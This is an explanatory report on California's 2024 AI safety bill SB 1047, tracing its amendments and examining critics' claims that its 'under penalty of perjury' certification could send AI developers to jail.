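# Claims that California's SB 1047 would have sent AI developers to prison for perjury

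## What was SB 1047, and what does "under penalty of perjury" mean?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because it never became law, no developer filed a document under it and no court interpreted it.

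In the summer of 2024, Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter in which founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer reported in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener called the claim "categorically false" in a letter of July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), which the campaign website Safe Secure AI published. (a16z is the venture investor Andreessen Horowitz.) The dispute was about the bill's requirement, at that point, that developers certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury". The question is whether SB 1047 exposed anyone to jail and, if so, for what conduct.

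### What the bill asked of developers

Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the bill aimed to set clear and predictable safety standards for developers of the most powerful systems. Its duties applied only to those who trained a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and over $100 million worth of computing power at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further, also came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which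 would have risen only with inflation.

These were high thresholds for 2024. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, and that an amendment had added the spending requirement to exclude startups from the bill.

The bill's target was "critical harm", and the definition was narrow:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
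- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where a human who did the same thing would be committing a crime;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training started, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled. Most of the other duties depended on the protocol, which had to describe the developer's safeguards, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The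 protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to carry it out as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review it every year and publish a redacted copy.

Before releasing a model, the bill also required the developer to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Once the model was in use, the developer had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The developer also had to report annually on its own compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside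 auditor each year. Until August, the perjury clause was part of the annual reporting requirement.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and compared them with procedures that the big developers already claimed to follow. A coalition of industry associations, however, had told the Senate that the bill would confuse developers about which standards applied and burden them without a matching gain in safety.

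The Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, could enforce the bill by bringing a civil action. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the final text allowed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, legal fees and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), but the bill's list of remedies did not include a jail term.

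Wiener slightly understated the enforcement power. In the July letter, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to the committee's account of the amended June text, an imminent risk to public safety was enough. The difference matters to a company's lawyers, but it doesn't affect the claim about jail, because the suit would have been civil either way.

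### The bill's path, and why the date of a claim matters

The Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times in under eight months. The dates and votes below come from the legislative history on Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1047* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
| March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30, May 16 | The Senate amends it |
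| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| June 5, June 20, July 3 | The Assembly amends it |
| August 19, August 22 | The Assembly amends it twice more |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| September 9 | The bill goes to the governor |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |

For the last two votes, Wiener's office announced counts that differ slightly from the official ones in the table. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49–15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29–9.

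Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to perjury. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. After the veto, he convened a working group, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

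*Bill Texts* (LegiScan, 2024) lists the original SB 1047, ten amended versions and the final version, twelve texts in all. Whether a statement about the bill was true therefore depends on which version was in print when the statement was made. For example, *SB 1047* (CalMatters, 2024) summarizes successive versions and shows a certification under penalty of perjury in the July 3 text, but an ordinary statement of compliance in the August 19 text. A critic who wrote on August 18 that developers would have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury was right, but the same claim was wrong by August 20. A reader who checks the claim against the final text today will not find the perjury requirement.

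In June, the Assembly also removed a provision in early versions that let a developer escape most duties by determining in advance that its model could not have hazardous capabilities. Until August, the bill required developers to submit the certification to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then dropped the office from the bill and made the Attorney General the recipient. Committee analyses can mislead readers because they sometimes describe a version of the bill that is not yet in print. For example, the June 18 analysis covers the bill "as proposed to be amended", and that version was printed on June 20.

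### Civil and criminal liability

The jail claim depends on the difference between criminal and civil cases in American law. A criminal case concerns a breach of the criminal law. *The Differences between Criminal Court and Civil Court*, LawHelp's guide for the public, explains that only a lawyer for the government can file one. A conviction can lead to a fine, incarceration or both. Civil cases cover nearly everything else, from car accidents to contract disputes. The loser may have to pay money or give up property, but does not go to jail for losing.

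The standard of proof also differs. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The side that sues in a civil case ordinarily needs only a preponderance of the evidence, according to *What Is the Difference Between Civil and Criminal Court?*, another lay guide. This means its version must be more likely true than not.

Under SB 1047, a developer that skipped its tests, wrote a poor protocol or released a model it should have held back would have faced a civil suit by the Attorney General, which could not have led to a prison sentence. A newcomer could easily mistake such a suit for a prosecution because the state brings it, but government agencies bring civil suits too, and a civil penalty is money, however large the sum.

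The people in this dispute used "jail" and "prison" more or less interchangeably, and Wiener's letter uses both for the same threat. The usual distinction in California, according to the Santa Clara County Superior Court, is that a misdemeanor can bring up to a year in jail, while a felony, a more serious crime, can lead to state prison. The difference matters little here because both require a criminal conviction.

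Earlier versions of SB 1047 tied a developer's certification to perjury, which was already a crime in California. The bill's safety duties did not create a crime, so any risk of jail had to come from the existing perjury law.

### What the signature does

Courts and public offices often need a person to vouch for facts and face consequences for lying. Traditionally, the person swears an oath before an official that a statement is true, and a deliberate lie is then perjury. Doing this for every form would be slow, so California lets people vouch for facts in writing instead.

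Under section 2015.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, where state law calls for a sworn written statement, an unsworn one can be used "with like force and effect" if the writer declares it true under penalty of perjury (Counsel Stack, a free legal database, *Cal. Code of Civil Procedure § 2015.5*). A few things still require an oath, including depositions (testimony that lawyers take before trial) and oaths of office. The writer must sign and date the statement and either name the place in California where they signed it or state that the declaration is made under California law, according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

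In *Kulshreshta v. First Union*, the California Supreme Court explained that declarations made under penalty of perjury may in some circumstances replace live testimony under oath. *Certification Made Under Penalty of Perjury* (2016), a form from the San Diego County Assessor/Recorder/County Clerk, consists of one sentence declaring the foregoing true and correct, followed by blanks for a signature, a place, a date and, if there is one, the name of a firm. A person signs the declaration even when it concerns a company, and under SB 1047 that person would have been the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

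The phrase "under penalty of perjury" creates no new offence. It applies the existing crime of perjury to whatever the signed document contains. Perjury requires, roughly, that the signer knowingly stated something false that mattered. The Legislature's lawyers noted in their summaries of the versions of SB 1047 in print before August 19 that the bill would be "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". Those summaries supported critics who said that the bill touched criminal law, at least while the clause was in the bill.

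Most California drivers have signed a statement under penalty of perjury, because every original application for a driver's licence requires one, as Counsel Stack's *Cal. Vehicle Code § 12802* shows. The Department of Motor Vehicles may require the same for any other document filed with it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Flores* (1995) describes a man who made a false statement of this kind when he went to the department's Covina office for a duplicate licence in July 1991. He ticked a box to say that he had never had a licence suspended, although he had earlier had to hand over a suspended one, and he signed beneath the warning about perjury.

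Wiener used the same example in July 2024, when he compared a developer's certification to a driver's licence application or a tax return. The comparison describes the legal mechanism correctly, since the words and the crime are the same, but it is weaker on what is being certified. The man in Covina was answering a question about his own past and knew the answer. An officer who certifies that a company has met its safety duties is partly reporting facts of that kind, such as whether the tests took place, and partly judging what a new and poorly understood model might do.

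## Who said that developers would go to jail, and how did the bill's author reply?

The critics who warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could put developers in jail were not all making the same claim. They made four, and some critics made several at once:

- Developers could go to jail because somebody else misused their model in a way they had not foreseen.
- Developers could go to jail because they predicted that a model would be safe and were wrong.
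- Developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model to the regulator.
- The bill imposed "criminal liability" on developers, for conduct that the speaker did not specify.

Jailing developers for somebody else's misuse would have been an extraordinary rule, since they might have done nothing wrong. Jailing them for a wrong prediction would have been nearly as harsh. Jailing them for misrepresenting a model is much closer to an ordinary description of perjury, and Wiener accepted a version of it. The phrase "criminal liability" on its own is hard to confirm or dispute, because a listener can take it to mean any of these three.

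### From February to the Senate vote

Chris Lengerich (2024) gave the earliest of these warnings in an online post on February 9, two days after Wiener introduced the bill. Early versions let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" in advance. Lengerich objected that the bill applied criminal law to the accuracy of this forecast. "If you get your future prediction wrong, you might go to jail," he wrote.

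He then asked whether it is "actually possible to perjure a future prediction". He left the question open, although his claim depends on the answer. He argued that predictions of this kind vary wildly, even among people with good evidence, because they combine uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about society.

Lengerich also worried that a company afraid of perjury charges might not look for dangers in its model, since evidence it never collects can't contradict what it signs. He thought this would probably happen, and compared it to companies becoming hostile to whistleblower investigations because they fear liability. This concern applies even if no court would ever convict anyone for a bad forecast.

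By May the prison claim was common enough that Wiener, the bill's author, answered it in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He published the letter on May 20, the day before the Senate vote, in response to what he called a "flurry of posts on social media". He wrote that the bill did not threaten prison "for anyone based on the training or deployment of any models", and called the contrary claim baseless. He wrote that the bill carried criminal penalties only for perjury, which he described as "intentionally lying to the government", and that honest mistakes do not lead to perjury convictions. He also defended the clause, arguing that the dangers were serious enough to justify criminal penalties for anyone who deliberately lied about them.

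From the start, Wiener denied that developers could go to prison for building or releasing a model, but he agreed that they could for lying about one. Several of his critics responded only to the denial.

Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, did address both parts soon after the Senate vote. In *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the certification made developers "criminally liable for user conduct beyond their control", a strong form of the misuse claim. Ball granted that perjury means lying, but asked what lying could mean when a developer has to certify that nobody can misuse its model. He looked for an answer in the bill's provisions on jury instructions.

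The newsletter From the New World went further in the same weeks, warning that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". This combined the misuse claim with the prediction claim and dropped Lengerich's "might". Both newsletters also cited the Senate Appropriations Committee, which estimates what bills will cost the state. The committee had listed higher incarceration costs among the bill's possible expenses, and From the New World quoted a figure of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for the counties. This was a fair point against anyone who said the bill had nothing to do with prison, but it does little to support the newsletter's own claim, because the quoted sentence tied the cost to "the expansion of felony perjury". The committee was allowing for people who made false statements, and the quoted passage does not mention people who failed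 to foresee something.

### The Chamber of Progress and its rejoinder

Transformer listed the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, among the organisations through which large AI companies were opposing the bill, whether or not each member agreed with its position. The group's campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, is undated but responds to Wiener's May letter. The group said that the bill set developers an impossible task, to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone's use of their tool, and that failing at it "could result in being charged with perjury".

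To show how this might happen, the group quoted an article that Ball had written for *The Orange County Register*. In Ball's example, a skilled hacker with poor English wants to break into a wastewater plant. He writes the malicious code himself and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email in the name of the plant's IT director. The model could not distinguish this request from one by a teacher who wanted to show staff what a fraudulent message looks like. Ball wrote that developers in this situation "might be investigated for perjury", and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

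The Ford example shows well why developers can't foresee every use of a general tool. It is less helpful on perjury, because nobody in it makes a false statement. Ford doesn't sign a document about bank robbers before it sells a car, whereas a developer under SB 1047 would have signed something. Whether the developer could have committed perjury depends on what it signed and what it knew at the time. Ball's wording was also more careful than the headline version of the claim, because he wrote of an investigation, not a jail sentence.

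The Chamber of Progress then responded to Wiener's "complaints" that the bill did not threaten prison. It wrote that "the bill text is clear" and quoted the requirement that developers "submit to the Frontier Model Division a certification under penalty of perjury". It added that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

The rejoinder quoted the bill accurately, and a reader who had heard only that SB 1047 "doesn't threaten prison" would have been right to feel misled on finding the perjury clause in the text. But Wiener had named perjury in his letter as the bill's one criminal penalty, and his denial applied only to training or releasing models. Both sides accepted that the clause existed, and the rejoinder did not establish what a developer would have to do to break it.

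### June 19: three claims in one interview

The campaign grew in June, when Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives, Transformer reported. On June 19 the firm also published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an edited podcast interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. The interview is often cited as a source of the jail claim, but it contains three different claims in three places.

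In the introduction, a16z gives the most careful version of the claim. It describes the planned Frontier Model Division and warns that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the division could mean jail for perjury. This misrepresentation claim specifies the conduct, the recipient of the false statement and the crime. Only the word "misrepresenting" is imprecise, because it can cover an innocent error as well as a lie.

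In the interview with Midha, the a16z interviewer said that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". In later arguments, people often misattributed this phrase to Midha. The interviewer did not say which cases would be criminal, and went straight on to say that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their model for an attack. A listener could easily conclude that failing to prove this would be the crime.

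Midha answered as if developers could be jailed for what other people do with their models. He called it misguided to impose "civil and criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad", and said that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin just to advance the state of the art". The conversation had earlier been about jail for misleading an agency, and nobody in the published version pointed out the change.

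A coalition of free-market groups used similarly general language that month. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California SB-1047* called the bill's combination of caution and liability, "both criminal and civil", incompatible with open-source software. It also said that developers could face criminal and civil liability "for actions beyond their control". Neither passage mentioned false statements.

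### The Y Combinator letter

The best-known version of the claim came two days after the a16z interview. On June 21, Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) was the first to report a letter from Y Combinator to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the two Assembly committees then considering the bill. The letter was the firm's first public position on SB 1047. Y Combinator's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, said it had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours".

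Politico counted more than 140 startup founders among the signatories, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies. According to ITPro, the letter's four main complaints were the burden of liability, the threshold for coverage, the shutdown requirement and vague drafting. The sentence about jail was part of the liability complaint.

Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) reprinted that passage. The founders began by saying that responsibility for misuse should fall on those who abuse the tools, a view that many people outside the industry share. They also argued that developers can't predict every application of a model, and that liability for unintended misuse would put off investors. They then wrote that the perjury penalty would mean that developers could be jailed "simply for failing to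 anticipate misuse of their software", a claim that Wiener later attacked. They added that no other product in the world faced such a standard of liability.

With the word "simply," the founders were saying that developers could go to jail for a failure of foresight, even if they had not lied. Their comparison with product liability also gives this impression. They named perjury, which concerns a signed statement, as the source of the danger, but the comparison makes the danger seem to come from the harm that a product does.

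The claim became broader as other people retold it. Politico paraphrased the founders as arguing that "any misuse of their software could send them to jail", leaving out the condition that they had failed to anticipate the misuse. Politico noted that the argument was already being repeated across the internet.

Wiener replied in the same article, "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison," and called the founders' fear "completely and utterly untrue". His reply was understandable as an answer to the letter, but it was broader than what he had written in May. The word "anyone" was an overstatement, because the perjury clause was in the bill on June 21 and, by Wiener's own account, a person who deliberately lied in a certification would have committed a crime.

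### What Wiener denied and conceded on July 1

Ten days later, in the letter to both firms that Safe Secure AI published, Wiener quoted the sentence about failing to anticipate misuse and called it "a scare tactic" meant to convince founders that they would go to jail if something went wrong with a model they built. He wrote that perjury would not include good-faith mistakes, harms that result from a model, or incorrect predictions about how a model will perform.

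This list answers two of the four claims. If neither harm caused by a model nor an incorrect prediction is perjury, the misuse and prediction claims both fail. Wiener's reason for both was that perjury requires a person to knowingly make a false statement. He cited no statute or case, so his argument depends on whether that description of the law is correct.

In his reply to a16z, he quoted the phrase "civil and in some cases criminal liability" and called it misleading. He said it wrongly suggested that the bill covered startups and left out who would be liable. Criminal liability, he wrote, was "limited to people who intentionally lie to the government".

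Wiener agreed that the bill carried criminal liability but objected that a16z had not said for what. He did not call the phrase false, and he could not have done so without contradicting his May letter. He also did not quote or answer the sentence in a16z's introduction about misrepresenting a model to the agency. If "misrepresenting" means lying, that sentence has nearly the same meaning as Wiener's concession.

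Wiener overstated his case too. In the same passage he told founders that the criminal exposure they feared "simply does not exist in the bill". That is true of honest mistakes, if his account of perjury is right, but not of lies. He also exaggerated the claim he was rebutting. The founders had written that developers "could" go to jail, but Wiener, summarising the two firms' statements, accused them of saying that the bill "will send model developers to prison".

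### The more careful critics

Better criticism followed in the summer. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng (2024) paid closer attention to what developers would have to sign. Ng founded the research team Google Brain, and Fortune (2024) listed him among the prominent AI scientists opposed to the bill. He pointed to the requirement that the certification analyse the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model might reasonably cause or enable. He wrote that leading researchers disagree about this, and asked how a team of developers could work it out and declare it under penalty of perjury. "Committing perjury could lead to fines and even jail time," he wrote.

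That last sentence is correct. Ng argued that the subject was so uncertain that developers could not be confident of staying within the law. This is a milder version of the prediction claim than Lengerich's, since Ng did not say that a wrong answer would itself be a crime. He even suggested that a developer could rely on expert advice as a defence, "to demonstrate that you had no intent to lie", and so accepted Wiener's main point that perjury depends on intent.

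Ng was less careful when he imagined how a case might go. He described a developer who releases a model with safeguards it sincerely thinks reasonable, and an aggressive prosecutor who persuades a jury years later that they were not. Such hindsight is a real problem for any standard based on reasonableness. But the bill's duties to take reasonable precautions were civil, so losing such a case would not have meant a conviction. Ng moved from the perjury clause to the civil duties without distinguishing them, and a reader could wrongly conclude that unreasonable safeguards meant jail.

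The critics made their fullest case on August 2, when a16z (2024) answered Wiener's letter. The firm first defended its phrase about criminal liability as evident from the plain text of the bill. But it misquoted the phrase as referring to liability for "startups and their founders". In the June interview the words were "model developers", as Wiener had correctly quoted. The change is awkward for a16z, because Wiener had complained that the firm suggested startups were covered. Still, a16z was right that the bill did not exempt startups as such. The bill set thresholds for computing power and cost, and the firm pointed out that some AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models.

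On perjury, a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that the crime requires purposeful conduct, though it said the precise legal standard was willfulness. It then made an argument that was not in the June letters. The certification had to assess the harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The firm argued that such statements are inherently imprecise, so the officer who signs has to decide which risks to include and how to describe them. An officer who left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood" might face criminal liability.

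The firm expected lawyers to tell companies to protect themselves by listing every risk they could think of, which would leave the state with long documents containing little useful information. a16z cited research on financial reporting that found more disclosure, above a certain level, was associated with worse decisions by analysts. It also thought the expense would fall hardest on startups, which have to hire outside lawyers, while large companies already employ plenty. It said that, to its knowledge, no government had ever required software developers to certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury, let alone before the products went on sale.

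The argument is weakest on the officer who leaves something out, because by a16z's own account of the law, an omission would need to involve more than poor judgement to be a crime. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this point. Cautious lawyers give defensive advice about small risks as well as large ones, so the clause could have made certifications longer, more expensive and less informative even if no prosecutor ever used it. Wiener's July letter was about who could be convicted and did not address this effect.

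The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation raised a different problem in *California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance*. It warned that officials who believed a developer had misled them could bring perjury charges, and might decide arbitrarily whether the developer's mistakes were honest. On this view, honest mistakes are not crimes, but the problem is who judges honesty. This is a more serious worry than the one in the Y Combinator letter, because an investigation or a trial can harm a developer who is not guilty of anything.

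*Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which the think tank Brookings published two days before the veto, quotes a claim that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Brookings presented this as the most hyperbolic form of the idea that any mistake in a safety filing could lead to jail. It did not name the speaker, so the remark shows how heated the argument became but can't be attributed to any particular critic. The remark also goes further than all four claims, because it would make research itself the offence. Wiener had said in May that the Division could not even sue a developer.

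### Which text each critic was describing

The California Legislature's list of amendment dates makes it possible to match most of the claims to a version of the bill.

| Date in 2024 | Speaker | Text in print | Jail or criminal liability for what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Lengerich | February 7 | A wrong prediction |
| After the May 21 vote | Ball, in Hyperdimensional | May 16 | Other people's misuse |
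| After the May 21 vote | From the New World | May 16 | Failing to predict how people use a model |
| Undated, after May 20 | Chamber of Progress | Quotes a provision removed in June | Unforeseen misuse |
| June 19 | a16z's introduction to the Midha interview | June 5 | Misrepresenting a model to the agency |
| June 19 | a16z's interviewer | June 5 | Not specified |
| June 19 | Midha | June 5 | Other people's misuse |
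| June | R Street Institute coalition | Cites a provision removed in June | "Actions beyond their control"; elsewhere not specified |
| June 21 | Y Combinator and founders | June 20 | Unforeseen misuse |
| Undated, summer | Ng | Matches wording in the July 3 text | Perjury, on questions too uncertain to answer safely |
| August 2 | a16z | July 3 | Leaving a risk out of a certification |

The Assembly's amended text came out only a day before Y Combinator's letter, so founders who signed within 48 hours may well have been thinking of the previous version. The coalition's letter had a similar problem, since part of it attacked the exemption for models that a developer had found to be safe in advance, which was gone by the end of June. Neither change affects the jail claim, because both the old and the new text required a certification under penalty of perjury. Every dated claim in the table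 came before August 19, while that requirement was still in the bill.

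## What did the bill require developers to swear to?

The July 3 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required a developer to certify under penalty of perjury that it had complied with section 22603, which contained the bill's safety duties. The developer had to do this within 30 days of releasing a model and again every year. It did not have to swear that the model was safe or that nobody would misuse it. But some of the duties were open-ended, so an officer certifying compliance with them was vouching for a judgement as well as for facts.

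Earlier versions of the bill differed, which matters for critics who wrote before July. LegiScan lists nine texts printed between February 7 and July 3, and the table shows the perjury wording in seven of them. In the table, "sworn" means under penalty of perjury.

| Text (2024) | Basis for exemption, before training | Compliance, after training or release | Compliance, every year | Clause protecting developers' good-faith errors |
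|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Sworn | Unsworn | Unsworn | No |
| April 8 | Sworn | Unsworn | Unsworn | Yes |
| April 16 | Sworn | Sworn | Sworn | Yes |
| May 16 and June 5 | Sworn | Sworn | Sworn | Yes |
| June 20 | Dropped | Sworn | Sworn | No |
| July 3 | Dropped | Sworn | Sworn | No |

### February to early April: one sworn certificate

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, had one perjury clause, section 22603(a)(3). It applied to developers that wanted to avoid most of the bill's duties.

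Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. A developer could make the determination if it expected the new model to score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks. The comparison model had to either already have a determination or fall outside the bill and plainly lack hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to give the Frontier Model Division the basis for its conclusion in a document signed under penalty of perjury.

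So the clause required the developer to give its grounds. A company might have written that its last model had passed certain tests, that it would train the new one on less data, and that it therefore expected lower scores. The first two statements are facts about the company's past and its plans, but the third is a forecast. Lengerich, who complained on February 9 that the bill applied criminal law to predictions, was objecting to the right clause, since the only sworn document in the bill then concerned a model that did not yet exist.

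The February text also required two unsworn certifications. A developer that made a positive safety determination after training, based on its test results, had to certify its compliance and describe the tests. A developer whose model had no determination had to certify its compliance every year. Oddly, the text made a company swear to its reasons for claiming exemption from the safety duties but required no oath from one that accepted them in full.

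Between February 7 and April 8, the Senate added a clause on honest mistakes. Under section 22603(a)(4) of the California Legislature's April 8 text, a developer that made a "good faith error" about a positive safety determination still counted as complying with the rules on determinations if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had skipped.

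A developer that discovered its mistake six months after training would have been too late to use this protection. The clause treated the developer as compliant with one subdivision of the bill, which would have helped in a civil suit by the Attorney General, but it did not mention perjury. In a perjury case, an honest developer would have had to rely on general perjury law, which, according to Wiener, punishes only people who knowingly lie.

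### April 16: the perjury words spread

The largest expansion came on April 16, when the California Legislature's text added "under penalty of perjury" to the certification after training and to the annual certification. This raised the number of sworn filings from one to three. The annual filing applied to exactly the developers that had not previously had to swear to anything.

The same amendments also softened other parts of the bill. They renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, changing "shall" to "may" in the clause on whether a developer considers if its model qualifies. They also fixed a gap in the good-faith clause. Under a separate provision, relying on an "unreasonable" determination did not excuse a developer from its other duties. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk,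 so this provision might still have applied to an honest developer that reported its error in time. The April 16 text made clear that an error reported in time did not count as unreasonable.

The annual certification had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, the results of testing, and the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. It also had to include any other useful information the Division requested, so this state office, which did not yet exist, would have had some control over what company officers had to put in a sworn document.

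Compliance had a broad meaning in this version too. One duty was to "implement all covered guidance", which included relevant guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as well as industry best practices. The April 16 amendments had removed some items from that list, such as practices generally recognised by experts in academia or the nonprofit sector, but one officer could still have had a lot to vouch for.

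The Senate passed the May 16 text. Its three perjury clauses are the same as those in the California Legislature's June 5 text, which marks the changes made since May 16 and shows none in those clauses. On April 16, the certification after training had applied to developers whose models qualified for an exemption after testing. By May 16, a developer had to file it whether or not the model qualified.

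Two of the critics' claims were closer to this version of the bill than to later ones. In its June 19 introduction to the Midha interview, a16z warned of jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the Division, and the bill's text at the time required a sworn account of a model's hazardous capabilities. Ball had written after the Senate vote that a developer would have to certify that nobody could misuse its model. That overstated the duty, which was to put in place "reasonable safeguards and requirements" against misuse. But his claim had some basis, because the stated purpose of those safeguards was to "prevent an individual from being able to use" the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

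Under the June 5 amendments, a developer seeking an exemption had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The amendments specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This was a concession to developers who feared that the bill required them to prove a negative, though the sworn certificate still covered a model they had not yet trained.

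### June 20: the forecast goes, and so does the good-faith clause

That certificate was dropped from the bill two weeks later. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had objected that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they could not know whether a model was safe without training it, and could not train it without first deciding that it was safe. The first point was fair, but the second was wrong because a developer could train a model without claiming the exemption, as long as it met the safety duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the objection in its June analysis and agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing.

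The committee also wanted to abolish the exemption because it thought a bill based on the idea that very large models are inherently risky should not excuse some of them completely. According to Plural Policy, the committee approved the amended bill 8–0 on June 18.

The amendments removed the exemption, the sworn statement of its basis and the accompanying good-faith clause. Developers no longer had to swear to the grounds for a forecast about an untrained model, the requirement Lengerich had criticized, but they also lost the only provision that expressly protected honest errors. When Wiener told founders on July 1 that good-faith mistakes were not perjury, the bill no longer mentioned such mistakes, so his assurance depended entirely on general perjury law.

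The committee rewrote the two sworn filings that remained. Instead of certifying after testing, a developer now had to certify compliance within 30 days of first making a model available. The annual certification now applied only while the model, or a version of it that the developer controlled, was in commercial or public use or available for such use. A company that trained a covered model and never released it would therefore have had no sworn document to file. This supports Wiener's written claim in May that the bill did not threaten prison for training a model.

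The amendments also deleted the Division's power to add items to the annual filing and instead required the signer to describe how he or she had checked the company's compliance. They replaced the duty to implement all covered guidance with a duty to "consider" applicable guidance, which is much easier to certify honestly.

### The July 3 filings

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved further changes on July 2 by 9 votes to 1, and the amended text was printed the next day. The perjury requirements stayed the same in substance, but a new subdivision on audits moved them to sections 22603(f) and 22603(h), the numbers used in most later discussion.

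Section 22603(f) governed the annual certification. The chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer" had to sign it, in a format and on a date that the Division would set. At a minimum, it had to contain:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model, or versions derived from it, "may reasonably cause or enable", together with the result of the developer's own assessment before release;
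- an assessment of the risk that the safety and security protocol might fail to prevent such harms even if the developer followed it;
- a description of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests that supported the certification, and contact details for any outsiders the developer had relied on;
- from 2028, the latest report by an independent auditor.

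The first two items, which Ng and a16z attacked, are the hardest to fill in because an officer can't look up the magnitude of a harm that has never happened. The third is easier because an officer knows which documents he or she has read. Any test results the officer listed would also have been evidence of good faith if the certification was a sensible conclusion from them, and of bad faith if they flatly contradicted it.

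Section 22603(h) required developers to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of a model's release. It did not list what the certification had to contain or specify who should sign it. An individual would have had to sign, because a declaration under penalty of perjury needs a signature, but the company could apparently have chosen someone below the chief technology officer. A developer that had already certified a model did not need to file again for each version derived from it.

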